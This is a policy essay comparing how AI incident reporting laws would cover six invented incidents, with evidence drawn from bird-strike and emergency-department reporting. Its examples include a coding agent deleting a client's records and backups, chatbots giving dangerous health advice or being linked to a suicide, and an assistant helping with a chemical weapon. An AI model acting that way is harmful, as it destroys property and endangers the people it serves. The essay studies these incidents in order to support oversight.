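Exempting small firms is simple, because a firm can count its employees without a lawyer. It also saves a lot of money. Suppose 10,000 firms use AI for important decisions, and the 9,000 small ones make a fifth of the decisions and account for 20 of the year's 100 incidents. If monitoring costs each small firm $2,000 and finds all 20 incidents, the small firms spend $18 million, or $900,000 per incident.

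Requiring small firms to report only the incidents they learn about would be far cheaper. If reading a one-page explanation of the duty costs each firm $100, the total is $900,000. If complaints alert firms to ten of the 20 incidents, that is $90,000 per reported incident. Monitoring would find the other ten for an extra $17.1 million, or $1.7 million each. Based on these invented figures, Colorado's original rule, which exempted small firms from monitoring but still required them to report incidents they discovered, seems better than a full exemption or a full duty.

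The loss from a full exemption could also be worse than one incident in five, because some software sells almost entirely to small firms, such as screening tools for small landlords or scribes for dental practices. If every customer is exempt, the authority may not learn of a fault in that product unless the developer finds it.

Exempting certain uses concentrates the duty where AI decisions matter most, but firms need to know whether their own use is exempt. For example, SB 243 excludes chatbots that only provide customer service. SB 26-189 does not cover tools that a person uses solely to summarise or draft information for human review, and it exempts most uses by health-care providers that federal health privacy law covers. A reporting law with the same scope would not cover the AI scribe that dropped the word "null". Busy clinicians often miss such errors, although legislators presumably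 considered drafting low-risk because a human checks the result.

Exempting less severe events from reporting works better when anyone can recognise a severe one, such as a death or a stay in hospital. It is much harder to judge whether a tool has interfered with people's rights on a large scale, and a firm might pay a lawyer more to decide that than it would spend on several reports. Such an exemption also suits physical injury better than discrimination, which usually consists of many small harms that look serious only when someone adds them up.

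A duty to tell only the developer would be the easiest for most small firms, because they already contact the supplier when software goes wrong. Colorado's 2024 Act could have supported this, since it required a developer that received a credible report from a deployer to warn the attorney general and its other customers. But with two consecutive 90-day limits, the warning could have taken six months. The developer also had to disclose only risks arising from the intended uses of its system, so discrimination from an unintended use might not have been reported beyond the developer. A firm that runs a freely downloaded model may have no supplier to tell, so it would need to be able to report to the authority instead.

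### Large harms from small firms

The main objection to exempting firms by size is that small firms can cause large harms. A company with ten employees can run a chatbot for a million people or remove the safeguards from a powerful model. Williams and colleagues describe a developer's size as "not a good proxy for risk", although it is easy to measure and identifies the firms with the most resources. SB 53 partly reflects this objection, since its reporting duty covers every frontier developer regardless of revenue.

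The usual reply is that small firms will file poor reports if they cannot meet the duty. A property manager that must explain why its screening tool discriminates will guess, copy the supplier's explanation or send nothing. Thousands of vague reports could also make the serious ones harder to find, as in Takáts's model of banks. Williams and colleagues similarly fear that the quality of safety testing would decline if many more firms had to do it with too few experts available.

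These arguments mostly concern different duties. The reply is persuasive against requiring small firms to monitor, run statistical tests or investigate causes, since many lack both the data and the money. It is much weaker against requiring them to report a serious incident they already know about. A report that says "The chatbot told a customer to stop taking his insulin, and he is in hospital" explains little, but it is still a useful warning, and someone else can investigate.

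The objection about large harms also has limits, because a reporting duty on small firms would do little about deliberate misuse. A firm that removes safeguards to sell a hacking tool will not report itself. The original developer, the company hosting the model or the victims are more likely to reveal the misuse. The duty is most useful for honest firms whose products fail by accident.

For those firms, a short notice could include the date, the system's name, version and developer, and what happened. From January, deployers in Colorado will have to give rejected applicants the system's name, version and developer on request, as long as the developer has supplied those details. Deployers will therefore have most of the information needed for a useful first report, but no duty to send one.

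## Six incidents under each law: coverage, detection and overlap

Whether a small deployer must send even a short notice depends on what happened and who the deployer is. The easiest way to compare the laws on this point is to apply each to the same events.

The comparison below uses SB 53 as it stands, the EU AI Act as it will apply to new systems from August 2028, NHTSA's current crash reporting order, and Colorado's 2024 Act as enacted, although nobody ever enforced it. It assumes that each event fell within every law's territory. The New York and Illinois laws would give the same results as SB 53 because they share its definition of a critical safety incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's law instead tied incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

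### What happened, and who would know

The six events are invented, though the first resembles a real case that Wei and Heim mention, in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

1. A software contractor uses a coding agent built on a leading model. The agent deletes a client's customer records and the backups.
2. A small vendor sells hospitals a triage tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It ranks a man with sepsis near the bottom, and he dies after waiting four hours.
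3. A hiring tool scores disabled applicants lower than others with similar records.
4. A robotaxi hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg.
5. A startup builds a companion chatbot on a model that anyone can download. A user takes his own life after months of conversations with it.
6. A company sells a chemistry assistant built on a leading model. One of its users gets help from it with a chemical weapon, and the attack kills or seriously injures 80 people.

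| Incident | Who would notice first | Who could attribute it to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | The contractor or the client | The contractor, from the agent's log of commands |
| Triage death | Hospital staff | The hospital and the vendor together |
| Hiring tool | A rejected applicant may suspect it | The vendor, by comparing results across employers |
| Robotaxi | The operator | The operator, from sensor recordings |
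| Chatbot suicide | The family | The startup, if it kept the conversations, or the family, from his phone |
| Chemical attack | Emergency services | Whoever kept the logs, or the police, from the attacker's devices |

The robotaxi's operator often built the driving system too. In the other five cases, someone other than the AI's developer would probably notice the harm first, but might not recognize it as an AI incident. The contractor knows at once what deleted the records, but on a crowded night the hospital's staff may attribute a patient's death to the illness or the wait.

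### Who would have to report

The next table shows who would have to report each incident and to which authority. Where nobody would have to report, the word in brackets gives the reason. "Person" means the law does not bind the company involved, "event" means it does not list what happened, and "sector" means it does not cover that use of AI. Where two reasons appear, the legislature would have to amend the law on both points to require a report.

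| Incident | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Vehicle order | Colorado's 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Nobody (event) | Perhaps the model's developer, to the AI Office | Nobody (sector) | Nobody (sector) |
| Triage death | Nobody (person, event) | Vendor, to a national authority; the hospital informs both | Nobody (sector) | Nobody (event) |
| Hiring tool | Nobody (person, event) | Vendor, to a national authority; the employer informs both | Nobody (sector) | Employer, and vendor if it learns of it, to the attorney general |
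| Robotaxi | Nobody (person, event) | Nobody (sector) | Operator or manufacturer, to NHTSA | Nobody (sector) |
| Chatbot suicide | Nobody (person, event) | Perhaps the model's developer, to the AI Office | Nobody (sector) | Nobody (sector) |
| Chemical attack | Model's developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Model's developer, to the AI Office | Nobody (sector) | Nobody (sector) |

Each of the three American laws covers a different one of the six incidents, so their coverage does not overlap. None covers the deleted data, the triage death or the suicide.

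The EU column is the fullest, but this partly reflects the choice of cases, since hiring and emergency triage are both on the Act's high-risk list. The Act also has a single reporting duty for both safety incidents and violations of rights. Wei and Heim found that most reporting systems in other industries do not accept reports of both.

### The chemical attack, with a different weapon

SB 53 covers the chemical attack, which is the kind of event it was written to address. If the attacker had instead asked the assistant for help with a conventional bomb, and the bomb had hurt the same 80 people, the developer would probably not have had to report the attack. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include advice on conventional weapons. Such a case is plausible, because Wei and Heim list explosives attacks among the things that general-purpose AI has already helped people plan.

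One death is enough to meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, whatever weapon was used. The developer would still have to accept that its model had indirectly led to the deaths, and it might dispute that if the same advice was available in a library.

Neither law binds the company that sold the chemistry assistant, so it has no duty under either to tell anyone whether an AI system helped with the attack. Yet it may hold the only record of the conversation if its contract barred the model's developer from keeping data. The police could still find the conversation on the attacker's laptop or demand the company's records, so this gap is more likely to delay the discovery of the AI system's role than to prevent it.

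### The triage death and the hiring tool

The EU Act works roughly as its drafters intended for the triage death. Even if the tool counts as a medical device, a regulator should learn of the death under the device rules.

In the United States, an authority might learn of this death by another route. Wei and Heim note that hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and medical device makers must report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. But an agency that receives a report about a four-hour wait may not learn that software set the order of the queue.

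Colorado's Act covered health care, but only for discrimination. If the tool had ranked the man low because of his race, the hospital would have had to notify the attorney general once it discovered this. The hospital would not have had to give notice if the tool missed sepsis equally often in all groups of patients, even if more people died as a result.

Colorado's Act was stricter than the EU's on the hiring tool, since an employer in Germany that found only one case of discrimination would probably have nothing to report. But Colorado allowed 90 days for the notice, while the EU draft gives the employer 24 hours to tell the vendor.

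### The robotaxi, the chatbot and the deleted data

The EU AI Act does not require a report when a robotaxi breaks someone's leg, because cars follow their own sector's rules. This gap is harmless if those rules work well, but counts of reports under the Act will leave out robotaxis, one of the most visible uses of AI.

A companion chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so only the developer of the downloaded model could have a duty to report, and only if the model counts as posing systemic risk. That developer has no logs because the model runs on the startup's servers.

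*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, regulators knew which company to call, and Uber suspended its tests. But people had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority took an interest, so no company could recall them. Deepfake incidents fell sharply after the video platform TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but no similar fall followed later national and international measures. The paper's analysis cannot rule out other causes, but it suggests that when nobody controls the model, a law should cover the company that controls users' access, which here is the startup.

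In the EU, the model's developer must report the deleted data if losing the records counts as "serious harm to property", but only the contractor and the client are sure to know about the loss. The contractor would have an obvious reason to complain to the developer, since it will want somebody else to pay. Under SB 53, the loss would almost certainly be too small to require a report.

### Person, event or sector

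Sixteen of the 24 cells in the table are marked "nobody". Ten of those gaps result from which sectors the law covers, two from which events it covers, and four from both who must report and which events it covers. None results only from who must report. If California only extended SB 53 to deployers, all five gaps in the SB 53 column would remain.

That count understates the value of binding deployers. The forklift accident described earlier, in which an AI agent crushed a worker's foot, could easily have been a seventh incident, and the only gap in its coverage is who must report. A duty on deployers would also help in four cells that already name a reporter: the EU's cells for the deleted data, the suicide and the attack, and SB 53's cell for the attack. In each, the law relies on a developer that may never hear what happened.

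The laws that bind deployers are also the ones that cover particular sectors, so the two features are hard to separate. A legislature can bind every employer that uses a hiring tool because it has first decided that hiring matters. A law covering every deployer and every use of AI would bind nearly every business in the country. The EU Act avoids this by binding deployers only for listed uses.

Wei and Heim drew their framework from nine safety-critical industries. Its seven dimensions are the system's goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The framework has no dimension for sector. "Event" in the table covers two dimensions, the type of incident and how far the risk has materialised.

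The second of these has four stages, which the coding agent case illustrates. The agent has permission to delete backups, which is a hazard. The contractor connects it to a client's live database, which creates a dangerous situation. If the agent issues a delete command and a colleague cancels it in time, that is a near miss. If the records disappear, it is a harm event.

All six incidents caused harm, so the comparison makes the laws' coverage look broader than it is. With few exceptions, such as SB 53's category for deceptive models, the laws require no reports before harm occurs. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents are at all similar, a law that covered only serious harm would miss most of the incidents an authority could learn from, even if it bound everyone.

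### Bird strikes: adding a second reporter

The invented example of a thousand incidents was based on the assumption that deployers would find many that developers had missed. Real evidence on this, the best of which concerns birds, comes from other industries.

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that people report 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2015* (2022), that figure applies only to commercial aircraft at airports certificated for passenger service, between 2009 and 2013. The estimate was 47% for all civil aircraft at those airports, including private planes, and under 5% for private and business planes at small airports in the 1990s and early 2000s.

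Almost all wildlife strike reporting is voluntary. AviationPros' *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase* (2015) describes a study for the regulator that credited the regulator's outreach to the industry with producing more and better reports. Airport staff filed 61% of the reports in 2015, some of them after finding a carcass rather than seeing the collision.

Air traffic controllers are the exception to voluntary reporting, because since 2012 they have had to report every strike they learn of. Dolbeer and Miller (2017), in *Mandatory vs voluntary reporting*, measured what a compulsory reporter adds to a voluntary system by checking whether each strike that controllers reported from January to May 2016 was also in the voluntary database.

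| Reports, January to May 2016 | Number |
|---|---|
| Strikes that volunteers reported | 3,551 |
| Strikes that controllers reported | 1,181 |
| Of those, already in the voluntary database | 920 |
| Of those, new | 261 |
| All known strikes | 3,812 |

The new strikes that controllers reported made up 7% of the total, the same share as in the earlier study that Wei and Heim describe. Controllers also added details, mostly the exact time, to 162 strikes that volunteers had already reported. They supplied the reports for 10 of the 197 strikes that damaged an aircraft, or 5%. So although controllers had to report and knew of nearly 1,200 strikes, they added only about 260, because other reporters already knew about most of them.

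These figures also give a rough idea of how many strikes both groups missed. Biologists estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Here, voluntary reports serve as the marks, and 78% of the strikes that controllers knew about had one. If those strikes were typical, volunteers reported 78% of all strikes, and there were about 4,560 in total. Both groups would then have missed roughly 750. The true number missed is probably higher, because controllers may often hear of a strike from a pilot who then reports it. When two parties tend to notice the same incidents, their overlap makes the reporting look more complete than it is.

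Controllers, the second reporter, added more where the first reporter was weaker. They supplied the reports for 6% of known strikes on airliners and other transport aircraft, but 13% of those on private and business planes. AI incident reporting today is probably more like reporting in private flying than reporting by airlines, so a second reporter might add much more than 7%.

Other differences make the comparison less encouraging. A bird strike leaves blood, feathers or a dent, and people agree on what counts as one. Only 8% of the controllers' reports turned out not to be strikes. Bias in a hiring tool leaves no physical evidence, so an employer that had to report it could raise many more false alarms and still miss most of the real cases.

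### An emergency department: colleagues, patients and families

The emergency-room study mentioned earlier is closer to AI incidents because someone has to judge whether an error occurred. *Patient safety incident capture resulting from incident reports* (Reznek, Kotkowski and colleagues, 2015) followed every report to one American emergency department over 18 months. An experienced reviewer closed a report only if certain that nothing had gone wrong. A committee of doctors examined the rest and voted on whether there had been an error or a system failure, even if the patient was unharmed.

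| Who reported first | Reports | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| The department's own clinicians | 109 | 49 |
| Clinicians elsewhere, in or outside the hospital | 102 | 45 |
| Patients and families | 112 | 9 |
| Risk managers and administrators | 28 | 5 |
| Unknown | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 353 | 108 |

If only the department's own clinicians had reported, the hospital might have found 49 incidents instead of 108. This supports having a second reporter much more strongly than the bird strikes do. However, the study recorded only the first person to report each case, so the department's clinicians might have reported some of the other 59 later.

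Clinicians elsewhere probably found so many errors because they took over the patients. As Reznek and colleagues point out, nearly all emergency care ends with a handover, and the next clinician naturally reviews what the last one did. Some uses of AI have a similar handover. A ward doctor receives the patient whom the triage tool ranked too low, and a client opens the database that the coding agent just changed. Nobody takes over an applicant whom a hiring tool has rejected, so a reporting duty would reveal fewer of those errors unless it also required someone to review the rejections.

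Patients and families sent more reports than any other group in the table and found 9 incidents. The hospital had to read about 12 of their reports for each incident, compared with about two from clinicians. Earlier studies suggest that patients often complain about delays, manners or bills. A public channel for AI incidents would probably need a lot of staff relative to the number of incidents it uncovered, and deployers could save the authority work by screening complaints first. The authority would still have reason to listen to the public, since the family in the chatbot case may be the only people who know about the incident.

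Both studies measure whether more people find more incidents within one industry that already had a working system. Neither tests a law that makes deployers report. They suggest that a second group usually finds something new, but their estimates of how much differ widely.

### What public databases can add

Public databases might show how often a failed AI system's developer and deployer are different firms. The AI Incident Database lists alleged developers and deployers separately, so in principle one could count the entries where they differ.

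Such a count would be hard to trust. For example, it would include the Instagram case among those where the developer and deployer differ, because the database lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. Journalists may also name a famous model developer and leave out the small firm that used its model.

The database also misses most minor incidents. Abraham and colleagues compared its entries on self-driving vehicles with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing them. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for reporting delays did not change this much.

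Some of this difference is reasonable, since minor collisions are not newsworthy. But journalists watch self-driving cars closely, and they can seldom learn of an error in a hospital's triage queue. A database that tracks self-driving car incidents so poorly is unlikely to give a fair sample of triage errors.

Abraham and colleagues also warn that a rising count does not necessarily mean rising danger, because more people may be using the technology or reporting its failures. Between 2000 and 2015, for example, reported bird strikes rose by 130% while reported strikes that caused damage fell by 19%. A country that starts to require reports from deployers should expect its count of AI incidents to jump, even if AI has not become more dangerous.

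### Many reporters, many channels

Like AI, farm pesticides harm people in scattered places and through long supply chains. Wei and Heim describe how farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and most US states contribute to reporting on pesticides, with local systems passing information up to national ones. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of worker.

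By 2023, 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 cybersecurity incident reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicated each other. This makes the data hard to combine, and a company that has just suffered an attack has to work out which forms to file. AI incident reporting could end up with the same problems if each law adds reporters and its own channel for them. The hiring tool alone could lead to notices to Colorado's attorney general, a national authority in Germany and the European Commission, with nothing to show that they concern the same software.

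The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It recommends dividing responsibility according to what each party controls, what information it can obtain and how well it can respond.

Following that advice would not always lead to the same party in the six incidents. The contractor and the robotaxi's operator know both that something went wrong and that AI did it, so either could report within hours with almost no effort. The hospital knows of the harm but would need a record of the tool's rankings to see the cause. The hiring tool's vendor has the broadest information, but it may need the employers' help to learn which applicants are disabled. The startup may learn of the suicide only if the family contacts it. Everyone knows about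 the harm from the chemical attack, and the useful report comes from whichever company kept the conversation.
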